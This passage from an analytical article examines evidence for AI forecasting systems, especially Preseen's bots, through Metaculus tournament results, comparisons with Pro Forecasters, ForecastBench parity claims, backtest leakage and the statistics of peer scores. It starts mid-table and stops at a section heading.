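| Kimi K2 instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.3 |
| Hierarchical calibration added | −0.1 |
| Market price added | +3.7 |

Searching all at once made forecasts worse only on the statistical questions, not on the market questions, which are more like Preseen's.

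Murphy's abstract lists calibration among the parts that gave significant gains, but his tables show no significant overall gain from calibrating the full system. The single-prompt version that saw market prices and base rates improved by 2.7 points with calibration. Calibration apparently helps most when the raw forecasts are poor. If Preseen's research is as good as its investor says, calibrating its forecasts may add little.

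### Learning from resolved questions

Agarwal argues that Preseen's lasting advantage comes from feedback. Every question eventually resolves, so every forecast becomes a training example with a known answer. He calls this "the deepest part of the moat," meaning the advantage hardest for competitors to copy.

He doesn't say what Preseen does with the examples. It could use them to fit a correction like Platt scaling, to find bugs, or to train a model of its own. It probably can't use them to train the best closed models, because the companies that own those models would have to cooperate.

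When developers train a forecasting model, it answers the same question several times, a program scores the answers against the outcome, and training uses the scores as rewards to make the better-scoring behavior more likely. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that rewards based only on whether an answer was right can make calibration worse even as accuracy improves, because they penalize a confident mistake no more than a cautious one. Xu et al. (2026) report in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that adding the Brier score to the reward improves both accuracy and calibration.

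A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If an event has a true probability of 80%, a forecaster who says 95% will score better than one who says 80% whenever the event happens, which is four times out of five. Over many such questions, the 80% forecaster does better, with an average Brier score of 0.160 against 0.183, but the expected lead reaches two standard errors only after about 114 independent questions.

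It is hard to judge from scores whether a change to a forecasting system improved it. In Murphy's tests, question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, while the choice among 12 versions of the system accounted for less than 3%. If Preseen changed its software and its scores improved the next month, the only reason might be that the questions were easier.

The feedback is also slow. Preseen's forecast about colds won't resolve until 2040. The company can ask questions that resolve within days, but what it learns from them may not apply to questions that take longer. By the time a year-long question resolves, the base model used to forecast it will probably be obsolete, and a correction fitted to that model's errors may not work for its successor.

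Tuning forecasts to a faster substitute for outcomes can make them worse. Metaculus optimized a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring the model's forecasts closer to the combined forecast of the site's users, which is available long before a question resolves. The new prompt did better by that measure, but in the live fall 2025 tournament it averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original.

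### Why rivals can get similar feedback

Competitors can replay old questions instead of waiting for their own forecasts to resolve. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,568 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket with 18.8 million dated news articles, so an agent can research an event as if it were an earlier date and get its score immediately. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains on forecasts from several dates before each event resolved, which worked better than training on one date. But those forecasts all share one outcome, so they add less information than the same number of separate questions.

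Developers can also make new questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues generated theirs automatically from daily news. Mantic, a competitor of Preseen, started with about 848,000 numerical questions that had resolved in 2026 on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi. About 3,900 remained after it removed duplicates, low-quality questions, and questions about sports, weather and crypto prices. It then had language models write 45,000 more.

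Mantic trained a small model on the generated questions, as it explains in Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026). On 200 later questions, the model cost a fifteenth as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, but it was only about as accurate as that publicly available model.

Competitors may find old data harder to copy than old questions. To train its model, Mantic needed research tools that returned only what was available on a given date. Calling outside services would have taken about nine years, so Mantic built its own databases, including 1.32 terabytes of Wikipedia's revision history. Wikipedia keeps its old pages, but a school or procurement office may not. If Preseen has saved dated copies of such pages since fall 2025, competitors can't collect them now. Such an archive is probably the best argument that Preseen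 has a lasting advantage, but Agarwal doesn't say whether Preseen keeps one.

### How backtests leak

To keep later information out of his backtest (a test on old questions), Murphy restricted searches by date, had a second model discard results that mentioned later events, cut off data series at the forecast date, and blocked web pages that might show the answer.

He then had a third model check 2,272 search results from one of the two rounds of questions. The filters had removed 320 of the 341 leaks it found, along with 577 harmless results. Only 21 of the 1,375 results that reached the agent (1.5%) contained later information, but if each leak concerned a different question, they would have affected 21 of the round's 200 questions. Leaks can also raise scores considerably. When Murphy let BLF search without a date limit, its score on market questions rose by 14 points.

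The calibration step also used later information. To correct each forecast, Murphy fitted the formula to the outcomes of all the other questions, including outcomes still unknown on the forecast date. This hardly matters for BLF because the correction changed its scores so little, but using later outcomes could overstate the accuracy of a system that depends more on calibration.

The base model can also leak answers, because its training data may cover the event. Murphy found that Kimi K2's reasoning mentioned facts from after the forecast date on two of 113 questions from an older Metaculus tournament. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably fix this. Metaculus cites a study that measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the outcome. Xu et al. recommend testing trained models on questions that were still open during training.

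Preseen's tournament forecasts don't have this problem, because its bots answered before the events happened. But the company hasn't published a test of how much feedback from past outcomes has improved its forecasts. A good test would run the same base model on new questions with and without what Preseen has learned from old ones.

### How much a scaffold adds

Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth nine months of improvement in single-prompt bots. In the fall 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolds beat the single-prompt version of their base model by 5 to 11 points per question. Single-prompt bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing the lead by that rate gives a range of about six to twelve months, with nine in the middle. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) adds that the gain comes "only on top of the right model."

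The estimate is probably too high for an ordinary scaffold, because Metaculus chose the five bots after seeing the results, and some of them were probably lucky. Preseen's bot was probably one of the five, since it reportedly won.

Alexander's six-month estimate, which he gave without a calculation, is consistent with the low end of Metaculus' range. But he compared specialized systems with ChatGPT and Claude, which can search the web and use tools, unlike Metaculus' single-prompt bots. ChatGPT and Claude already have some of what a forecasting scaffold provides, so specialized systems should have a smaller lead over them than over Metaculus' bots.

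Metaculus also takes the falling rank of its best single-prompt bot as a sign that scaffolds are improving. But its best bot ranked 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, both about the top 10% of the field, so most of the relative decline came before fall 2025. The spring ranking also reflects differences in models as well as scaffolds, because Metaculus' best bot used GPT-5.1 all season, while nine of the ten highest-ranked outside bot makers who answered its survey used GPT-5.4.

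### What bot makers reported

Metaculus' fall 2025 survey of bot makers had 39 respondents, 29 of whom had won prizes. For spring 2026, Metaculus correlated practices with scores for 42 bots that had each answered at least 100 questions. Several of the apparent lessons from the fall had weaker support in the spring data.

| Practice | Correlation with score, fall 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
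|---|---|---|
| Capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 |
| Using more research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Spending more hours on development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

The surveys used somewhat different groups and measures of success, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, a practice that greatly improved forecasts in the fall should have shown some effect in the spring.

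Chance explains part of the inconsistency. When 33 features with no effect are tested, one or two will usually pass the standard 5% significance threshold. Four passed in the spring, but none remained significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Some of the four may have real effects, but the survey can't show which.

Larger surveys wouldn't settle what causes high scores. A maker who caps forecasts may also check for bugs every week, and the checking may be what helps. Makers whose bots do well may also be more willing to spend time and money on them, so high scores could lead to more development as well as result from it.

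Bots that used a formula to push forecasts away from 50%, as Platt scaling does when b is above 1, tended to score lower in the spring (correlation −0.30). The adjustment may have made good forecasts overconfident, or makers may have tried it because their bots were already doing badly. To find out, a maker would have to score the same bot's forecasts on the same questions with and without the adjustment.

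## Results against other bots and professional forecasters

Because a Brier score depends so heavily on how hard the questions are, Metaculus compares each forecaster with others who answered the same question.

### How Metaculus compares forecasters

The *peer score* starts from the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It subtracts the average of the other forecasters' logarithms and multiplies the result by 100:

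Peer score = 100 × (ln of own probability − average ln of the others' probabilities)

Suppose one forecaster gives an event 80% and two others give it 60% and 70%. If the event happens, the first forecaster's score is about +21:

100 × [ln 0.80 − (ln 0.60 + ln 0.70)/2] ≈ +21

If it doesn't happen, the three forecasters gave the actual outcome 20%, 40% and 30%, and the first one's score is about −55:

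100 × [ln 0.20 − (ln 0.40 + ln 0.30)/2] ≈ −55

Because the possible loss is so much larger than the gain, the 80% forecast scores above zero on average only if the event's true probability is above about 72%. The scores on a question always add up to zero. If the event happens, the forecaster at 70% gets +1 and the one at 60% gets −22.

A peer score of zero means average accuracy for that group of forecasters, so the same forecasts will score higher against weaker opponents. Preseen's bots averaged 18 points in spring 2026. A bot gets that score on a yes-or-no question if it gives the actual outcome a 60% probability when the others give it 50%.

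An ordinary peer score covers the whole time a question is open. A *spot peer score* uses only the forecasts standing at one moment, which in the bot tournament is when the question closes. A *head-to-head score* makes the same comparison between just two forecasters or teams. If the bots' team gives the actual outcome 60% and the Pros' team gives it 73%, the bots' head-to-head score is about −20:

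100 × ln(0.60/0.73) ≈ −20

### The reported win in fall 2025

Agarwal writes that Summer's bot won the fall 2025 tournament. Metaculus didn't name the winner in its later analysis, but reported that its own best entry came 10th. Agarwal's claim is probably true, since it would be easy to check against the leaderboards Metaculus publishes.

Even if he is, the win shows only that the bot did better than other bots. Metaculus' list of comparisons between bots and Pro Forecasters has no result for fall 2025, skipping from the second quarter of that year to spring 2026.

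### Second and fifth in spring 2026

The spring tournament ran from January 7 to April 15, 2026. Metaculus released a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it 90 minutes after it opened. It asked 327 questions and annulled 30 of them, leaving 297. The rules forbid human involvement in the forecasts, require a written explanation with each one, and let Metaculus inspect a bot's code.

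Preseen-Atlas came second of 173 bots and Preseen-Chestnut fifth.

| Rank | Bot | Total score | Average score | 95% interval for the average | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 5,442 | 18.90 | 15.2 to 22.6 | 288 |
| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 5,293 | 18.25 | 13.5 to 23.0 | 290 |
| 3 | SynapseSeer | 4,993 | 16.87 | 12.3 to 21.5 | 296 |
| 4 | manticAI | 4,690 | 16.01 | 11.7 to 20.3 | 293 |
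| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 4,162 | 18.26 | 11.9 to 24.6 | 228 |

When bots are ranked by total score, a missed question counts as zero, the score of an average forecaster. Chestnut averaged about 18 points per question, so it lost about that much on each one it missed. If it had kept up its average on all 297 questions, it would have scored about 5,422 and finished 20 points behind the winner.

Metaculus ranks bots by total score because a bot that answers only a few questions can get a high average by luck. The bot from FutureSearch, a Preseen competitor, answered 51 questions and came 41st, and winstonBot answered 137 and came 21st. Both would have placed in the top five by average score.

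Neither ranking method reliably separates the leaders. GreeneiBot2 beat Atlas by 149 points, but a bot can lose 300 points on a single forecast if it gives a 1% chance to an event that the others gave 20%, and the event happens. Metaculus concluded that none of the top ten bots had clearly separated itself from the rest.

The intervals for both Preseen bots are far above zero, so both were almost certainly better than the average entrant. But many entrants were weak. The field included 65 of Metaculus' own bots, some of which used models that were already old. An 18-point lead over that field is less impressive than the same lead over other companies' systems would be.

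The result also raises doubts about how much Preseen's data collection helps on questions like these. According to Metaculus, hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots, including two of the top three. Those two were presumably GreeneiBot2 and SynapseSeer, since Preseen is a company. GreeneiBot2 did at least as well as Atlas, and its maker says it uses commercially available search services and models. Preseen's unusual sources may help more with other questions, such as customers' questions about a particular country or industry.

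The tournament also doesn't measure how well Preseen updates a probability over weeks or months, which is one of the product's main features, because each bot needs to make only one forecast per question. Makers could also change their bots during the season, so Atlas's average may combine several versions of the software.

### Preseen's bots against individual Pros

Ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions, which Metaculus chose at random from each week's list, apart from some scheduling constraints.

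On a joint leaderboard for these questions, nine of the ten Pros had higher totals than every bot. GreeneiBot2 came 10th and Atlas 11th, both just ahead of the remaining Pro. Chestnut came 15th.

| Forecaster | Total score | Average score | 95% interval for the average | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Pro | 2,505 | 25.30 | 18.9 to 31.7 | 99 |
| Ninth Pro | 2,016 | 20.57 | 13.6 to 27.6 | 98 |
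| GreeneiBot2 | 1,926 | 20.49 | 14.4 to 26.5 | 94 |
| Preseen-Atlas | 1,871 | 19.29 | 10.2 to 28.4 | 97 |
| Tenth Pro | 1,840 | 18.58 | 10.5 to 26.6 | 99 |
| Preseen-Chestnut | 1,644 | 23.16 | 11.2 to 35.1 | 71 |

Chestnut looks much better by average peer score. Its 23.16 would have put it fifth on this leaderboard, ahead of six Pros. But it missed 28 of the 99 questions, and a peer score doesn't fully correct for which ones a bot misses. Even the best forecaster can gain very little on a question where everyone gives nearly the same probability, so if Chestnut missed several of those, its average would overstate its skill.

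Atlas missed only two questions, so it gives a fairer idea of how Preseen compares with the Pros. It averaged 19.3 points, compared with 22.6 for the ten Pros. The gap is fairly small, and Atlas's interval is wide enough that it may have been as good as any of them. But nine Pros scored higher than every bot, which is unlikely unless the Pros had at least a slight advantage.

Some of that advantage may have come from the ten Pros working together, since they could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. They also had three days for each question, while the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of that period. This timing favored the bots in one respect, because a Pro who forecast on the first day and never came back would have missed the latest news.

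The Pros may also have used AI. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis. If the Pros did so, the contest was partly between AI alone and people working with AI.

### The best bots against the Pros as a team

Metaculus mainly compares the combined forecast of the ten Pros with that of ten bots. It picks the bots with the highest total scores on questions the Pros didn't answer, to avoid choosing bots that were just lucky against the Pros. Both Preseen bots made the team in spring 2026. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

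| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6, calculated from the p-value |

The Pros have won every time, but their lead nearly disappeared between mid-2025 and early 2026. In the second quarter of 2025, when the bots gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, the Pros would typically have given it about 73%. In spring 2026, the Pros would have given it just under 61% when the bots gave it 60%.

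The bots' apparent decline before that is harder to interpret, because Metaculus asked only yes-or-no questions in 2024 and then added numeric and multiple-choice questions, on which the Pros tended to have a larger lead. The bots may therefore have been improving in early 2025 even as their scores got worse.

The bot team's score on yes-or-no questions rose from −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025 to −2.51 in spring 2026. Its score rose from −32.9 to −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and from −23.2 to +3.47 on numeric questions. Metaculus warns against reading much into these figures because the samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions in the spring comparison.

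Bots also have a practical advantage on some numeric questions. On a question about how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers, which is very tedious for a person to do on Metaculus' website. This raises the bot's score without making it a better forecaster. Metaculus converts such questions to a different format when it finds them, so this advantage probably doesn't explain much of the bots' improvement.

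Metaculus found that the top bot and the Pros were both well calibrated in the fourth quarter of 2024, but the Pros were more accurate because they gave higher probabilities to events that happened and lower ones to events that didn't.

Preseen's customers get forecasts from one system rather than the median of ten competing bots. In spring 2026, the highest-ranked bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Metaculus didn't give a figure for Atlas alone. Its results were very close to GreeneiBot2's, so it would probably have trailed the Pro team by a similar amount.

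Wilson found that four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring, and that bots took four of the top ten places. The summer team score doesn't show how Preseen's own bots did. It also covers a different group of ten bots from the spring score, because Metaculus chooses a new team each season, and the field had grown to 274.

### Why a tiny gap doesn't prove equality

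The summer gap of 0.26 points had a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. This is not the probability that the teams are equally accurate. A test with too few questions can give a high p-value even when one team is better.

A statistically insignificant gap does not show that bots forecast as well as the Pros. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the bots on Metaculus trailed the Pros by 8.9 points, and the 95% interval just included zero. In the next two seasons they lost by 17.7 and 20.03 points, and Metaculus put the p-value for the second loss at 0.00001.

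The recent intervals are narrower, but they still allow for a real difference between Pros and bots. The spring result is compatible with a Pro lead of almost 5 points or a bot lead of more than 2. The summer score is closer to zero but, judging by its p-value, less precise. Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise result, puts the Pros ahead by about 1 point, with a 95% interval from 4 points ahead to 2 behind.

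To make a good case for equality, Metaculus would have to decide in advance the largest gap that is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval falls within that limit. If it chose a limit of 2 points and scores varied as much as they did in the spring, it would need more than 300 shared questions, over three times as many as it had, and a measured gap of almost exactly zero.

Another reason to doubt that the teams were equally good in the spring is that the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, a result that lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time. The average scores were nearly even because the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots may have been slightly worse on most questions and much better on a few, perhaps when they found something the Pros had missed. If so, which team is better depends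 on how often the bots get those large wins, and 99 questions are too few to measure that well.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The strongest public claim that AI has caught up with human forecasters comes from another benchmark. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top one came from Cassi AI, whose bot finished sixth in Metaculus' spring tournament, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute doesn't name Preseen among them.

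By May, AI systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions, which make up half the benchmark and concern statistics such as share prices. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The institute considers these questions more significant because they often require judgment about unusual events.

A second leaderboard shows early results from dataset questions only, usually about ten days after a system enters. Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard. The institute expects many of them to keep that lead, but AI should be especially strong on dataset questions, where it helps to look up data and calculate base rates.

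The institute's statistical test has the same limits as Metaculus'. The p-value for a difference from the superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these differences is statistically significant, so the institute calls parity "likely". It describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

The larger weakness is that the superforecasters haven't made new forecasts for ForecastBench since 2024. Current AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would compare today. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

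Comparing published scores across dates can also be misleading. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's market questions, the superforecasters' published score fell by 4.7 points in four months because the reference value used to put scores on a common scale changed. Their underlying result hadn't changed since July 2024. A chart of AI systems rising past the superforecasters' falling score would exaggerate how quickly the systems had caught up.

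### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in defending them, but its arguments are worth taking seriously and some are clearly right. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* first objects that the institute compares constantly improving software with a human result from July 2024. The institute agrees that this is a problem but thinks the comparison is still informative.

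Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Its superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and it cites randomized trials in which teams did better than individuals. ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' predictions, which should cancel some individual errors but doesn't give forecasters access to documents that others have found.

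Good Judgment also criticizes the choice of questions. The market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls these dataset questions because sports and climate records can settle them. That isn't quite a fair test, since a database can also record who won an election, yet forecasting the winner may still take judgment. Good Judgment's broader point is stronger. Its clients ask about new risks and political situations with little data, and a benchmark with few such questions is weak evidence of who would answer them best.

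Its most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. An earlier post by the institute reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A system that copies an accurate price will look like an excellent forecaster without adding any information. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price, and that none demonstrably beat it. These findings make the result of Cassi's system on market questions much less impressive, though they don't prove that it copies prices.

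Good Judgment's own evidence is more limited. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based forecasts. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters stayed at 100% for a cut while the market was in the low 90s and the AI fell below 90%. The Fed cut rates, so the superforecasters scored best, but one decision can't show that 100% was the better forecast. The Fed makes only about eight scheduled rate decisions a year, too few to test quickly who predicts them best.

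Good Judgment also pointed out that the Pros had led the bots "by a large margin" in all of Metaculus' competitions. That fairly summarized the results published at the time. Metaculus published the spring results in September and the summer results in December, and neither shows a large lead for the Pros.

Those two seasons also address some of Good Judgment's objections to ForecastBench. The Pros forecast the same questions at the same time as the bots and could discuss them, yet the bots still came very close. Other objections still apply to FutureEval, because its questions resolve within months, many concern published statistics, and the Metaculus format doesn't require bots to update their forecasts. Good Judgment proposes a new contest with regular updates, longer deadlines and questions from real decision-makers. That would test a product like Preseen's much better than either benchmark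 does.

### Whether AI can pull ahead

Even if AI has reached parity with human forecasters, it may not get much better. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple software tools. They argue that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible, because some events depend too much on chance for any forecaster to be confident about them. They think skilled people are already near the limit of accuracy.

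It's easy to see how this could be true with Metaculus' scores. Take an event with a true probability of 70%. A forecaster who says 60% will, on average, lose only about 2 points to a perfect forecaster who says 70%:

0.70 × 100 ln(0.70/0.60) + 0.30 × 100 ln(0.30/0.40) ≈ 2.2

If the Pros' errors are usually no larger than that, even a perfect bot could beat them only by a small margin. The possible margin is larger for unlikely events. A forecaster who gives 15% to an event with a true probability of 5% loses about 5 points on average.

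The limit on forecasting accuracy depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has read the polls may give a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, while someone who has read early results from every district may give 95%. If AI can do far more of this reading than people can, as de Neufville argues, it could reduce some of the error that seems unavoidable to a person with three days to work on a forecast.

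Alexander, who quotes the prediction in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, generally disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan but admits he hasn't found a decisive refutation. His main counterargument is that single-prompt bots have been improving steadily, and if they continue at that rate, the best systems should be well past the best people by mid-2027. He also sees the question as a test of AI more generally, because if forecasting systems level off at the top human level, AI might do the same at other skills, such as persuasion and research.

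The 2026 results are consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that AI wouldn't pull ahead, which left open whether it would catch up. The bot team improved by about 1 point between spring and summer, but the margin of error was about 7 points, so the team could have leveled off or could still be improving quickly.

Alexander expects a good idea of the answer within a year of his July 2026 article and a decisive answer within two. How soon Metaculus can provide one depends on the size of the difference. If scores stay as variable as they were in spring 2026, a bot lead of 5 points would probably show up in a single season of about 100 shared questions. A lead of 2 points would take around 650 questions to detect reliably, or more than two years at three seasons a year.

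## Results in the Metaculus Cup and Market Pulse

In the bot tournament, each bot needs to make only one forecast per question. The Metaculus Cup also rewards forecasters for answering early and keeping their probabilities up to date, so it is closer to the service Preseen sells. It has spring, summer and fall seasons, and people and bots share one leaderboard. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports about fifty questions per season, including who would win Nepal's elections and whether the US would attack Iran.

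Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup. For the fall 2026 season, Metaculus (2026) promises new topical questions each week and $5,000 in prizes. Bots can't win prizes, but Metaculus recommends the Cup to bot makers who want to compare their bots with people.

### How the Cup rewards early answers

The Cup averages each peer score over the whole time a question is open, and a forecaster scores zero for the time before their first forecast. This multiplies a forecaster's advantage by their *coverage*, the share of the question's open time during which they have a forecast standing.

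Suppose that a question is open for 30 days and the rest of the field averages 60%. A bot answers 80% on the first day. A person who is just as accurate also answers 80%, but only after 15 days. If the event happens, each of them is ahead of the field by about 29 points for as long as they have a forecast standing:

100 × ln(0.80/0.60) ≈ 29

The bot had a forecast in place for all 30 days and gets 29 points, while the person gets 14. If the event doesn't happen, the bot loses 69 points and the person loses 35, so answering early helps only forecasters who are better than the field. If the true probability is 80%, the bot gains an average of about 9 points per question of this kind and the person gains about 4.6. Over fifty such questions, the bot would finish about 230 points ahead.

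Forecasters can also lose points by updating late. Suppose news moves the field from 60% to 90%, but someone who checks the site once a week stays at 60% for five of the 30 days. If the event happens, that person loses about 7 points through the delay. A bot can check every question every day, but few people with jobs will do that for a share of $5,000.

Customers also benefit from early and current forecasts, so it is reasonable for the Cup to reward such forecasts. But this means a bot can outrank people who judge the evidence better.

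### Third of 1,283 in spring 2026

Preseen's bot came third in the spring Cup, behind two people. Agarwal puts the field at 1,283, which places the bot in the top 0.25%.

That figure overstates how well the bot did, because most entrants answer only some of the questions. Just 54 forecasters answered more than three quarters of them. One of Metaculus' own bots, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news service, came 33rd in the same contest. That put it in the top 3% of the whole field, but it also ranked 33rd among those 54 forecasters, so most of them beat it. Third of about 54 is a fairer description of Preseen's result, which is still very good.

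Bots had been climbing the Cup's leaderboard quickly. In June 2025, the best one came 25th. Mantic's bot then came eighth of 549 in the summer 2025 Cup, the first time a bot had reached the top ten, and fourth in the fall. Before the summer Cup, participants had predicted that the top bot would score about 40% of the best people's average, but Mantic's scored more than 80% of it.

Even so, the Metaculus community's combined forecast would have finished five places above Mantic that summer. A high rank in the Cup doesn't by itself show that a forecaster adds anything to what a large group already knows.

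### The summer 2026 Cup

Preseen-Chestnut started the summer badly and was about 40th in early July, when Alexander wrote *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Two other bots, Laertes and manticAI, were in the top ten, as they had been in the spring. So were two people, Ben Shindel and a forecaster called MarcosO.

By August 20, Laertes had taken the lead. De Neufville published the top five:

| Place on August 20 | Forecaster | Person or bot | Points |
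|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laertes | Bot | 660.6 |
| 2 | Ben Shindel | Person | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Person | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi | Bot | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533.0 |

Bots held five of the top ten places. Preseen's bot wasn't in the top five and probably wasn't in the top ten. De Neufville works with the company and mentions its third place in the spring, so he would have had good reason to mention another high place.

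The August standings don't show who won or where Chestnut finished, because the contest ended in September. Laertes led by only 40 points, which Shindel could have made up on a single question. In November, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. He gave the Cup as an example and linked to a September 16 report in *The Economist*. His wording suggests that the bots finished strongly, but a human could still have won narrowly.

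The August table also doesn't show that Laertes was generally better than the best human forecasters. De Neufville compares results like these to exhibitions, and the strongest forecasters don't have to enter or answer every question. When Metaculus had its Pro Forecasters compete in the separate summer bot tournament, Wilson found that people took the top four places.

The next Cup opened on August 28, before the summer contest ended, and runs until January 1, 2027. This season the Metaculus community is also competing against a guest, the Spanish data journalist Kiko Llaneras. If the community's combined forecast beats him, Metaculus will add $2,500 to the prizes.

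### How much luck there is in fifty questions

Fifty questions are too few to show that Preseen's software got worse between spring and summer, or that its spring result was a fluke.

The spring bot tournament gives an idea of how much scores vary. The ten best bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, and Metaculus put their typical 95% interval at about 8.5 points wide. That was with 297 questions. The width of an interval depends on the square root of the number of questions, so with fifty it would be about 21 points:

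8.5 × √(297/50) ≈ 21

A bot that averaged 16 points over fifty questions could then have a true average from about 6 to 26, a margin of more than 500 total points in either direction. The Cup's scores may vary less, because averaging over time reduces the effect of a bad forecast that the forecaster later corrects. But even if they vary only half as much, the margin is about 260 points, twice the gap between first and fifth place on August 20.

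One confident mistake can lower a bot's score by hundreds of points. In early July, with much of the season left, that could have dropped a good bot far down the rankings.

A simplified model gives a sense of how much the two results should count. In this model, Chestnut competes against 53 other committed forecasters, as in the spring, who are all as good as one another. Chestnut is either as good as they are or better by one standard deviation of a season's luck, which would be a large advantage.

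| Result | Chance if Chestnut is average | Chance if Chestnut is much better |
|---|---|---|
| Third or higher | 6% | 28% |
| 40th or lower at the end of a season | 28% | 6% |
| 40th or lower with a third of the questions resolved | 28% | 12% |

A much better bot is about five times as likely as an average one to come third, as Chestnut did in the spring. Its 40th place is weaker evidence in the other direction because it came partway through a season, when skill had had less time to show. A final 40th place would be about five times as likely for an average bot as for a much better one, which would cancel out the spring result. If only a third of the questions had resolved, that ratio falls to a little more than two. On these assumptions, the two results together still slightly favor the view that Chestnut is better than most of the committed field.

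The bot tournament is much better evidence of Chestnut's ability, because Chestnut's high average there covers more than four times as many questions as a whole Cup.

The bad start may have causes other than luck. Chestnut skipped almost a quarter of the questions in the bot tournament, and if it was also slow to answer questions in the summer Cup, low coverage would have hurt its score. Preseen may have changed the software and introduced a bug, or the competition may have become stronger. Chestnut's scores on individual questions would help distinguish these explanations, since one huge loss would suggest a single bad forecast and many zeros would suggest missed questions.

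Telling two good forecasters apart takes far longer than one season. If individual scores vary as much as they did in the bot tournament, and two forecasters' scores have a correlation of 0.5, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between them would take about 440 questions. That is almost nine Cups, or about three years. Comparing teams takes fewer questions, because a team's median forecast is less erratic than one member's.

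Still, at least three of the five leaders on August 20 (Laertes, Shindel and manticAI) had also been in the spring top ten. If 54 equally good forecasters were ranked at random, this would happen only about 4% of the time. This is decent evidence that these three are better than the average committed forecaster, though such patterns are easy to find after the fact.

### The 15% chance of a bot winning

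In early July, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at 15%. Bots were already close to the best people, but a few bots competing against many strong people are still unlikely to win. If five strong bots compete against fifty equally good people, a bot will win about 9% of the time.

A bot that is better than each of fifty equally good people by one standard deviation of a season's luck would still win only about 13% of the time, because one of the fifty will usually have a very lucky season. If five such bots entered, one of them would win about 45% of the time. The best bot's place should therefore improve as more good bots enter, even if none of them gets better. This may explain some of the best bot's climb from 25th place to the top of the table.

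In July, 15% was a reasonable forecast of a bot winning for someone who thought that a few bots were about as good as the leading people, or slightly better. It was out of date by August 20, when a bot was in first place and four others were in the top ten. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.72 if a bot won and 0.02 if a person did, but neither outcome would show whether 15% had been right in July. However, Metaculus users had also underestimated Mantic a year earlier, and two cases in the same direction make it more plausible that they tend to underrate bots.

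The same forecasters gave a 95% chance that a bot would win a Cup before 2030. With three Cups a year, there would be about eleven chances. If a bot had a 15% chance each time and the results were independent, at least one would win with a probability of 83%:

1 − 0.85¹¹ ≈ 0.83

To reach 95%, the chance per Cup has to average about 24%. That increase is surprisingly small, given that forecasters had just watched bots go from 25th place to third in a year.

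### The Market Pulse win

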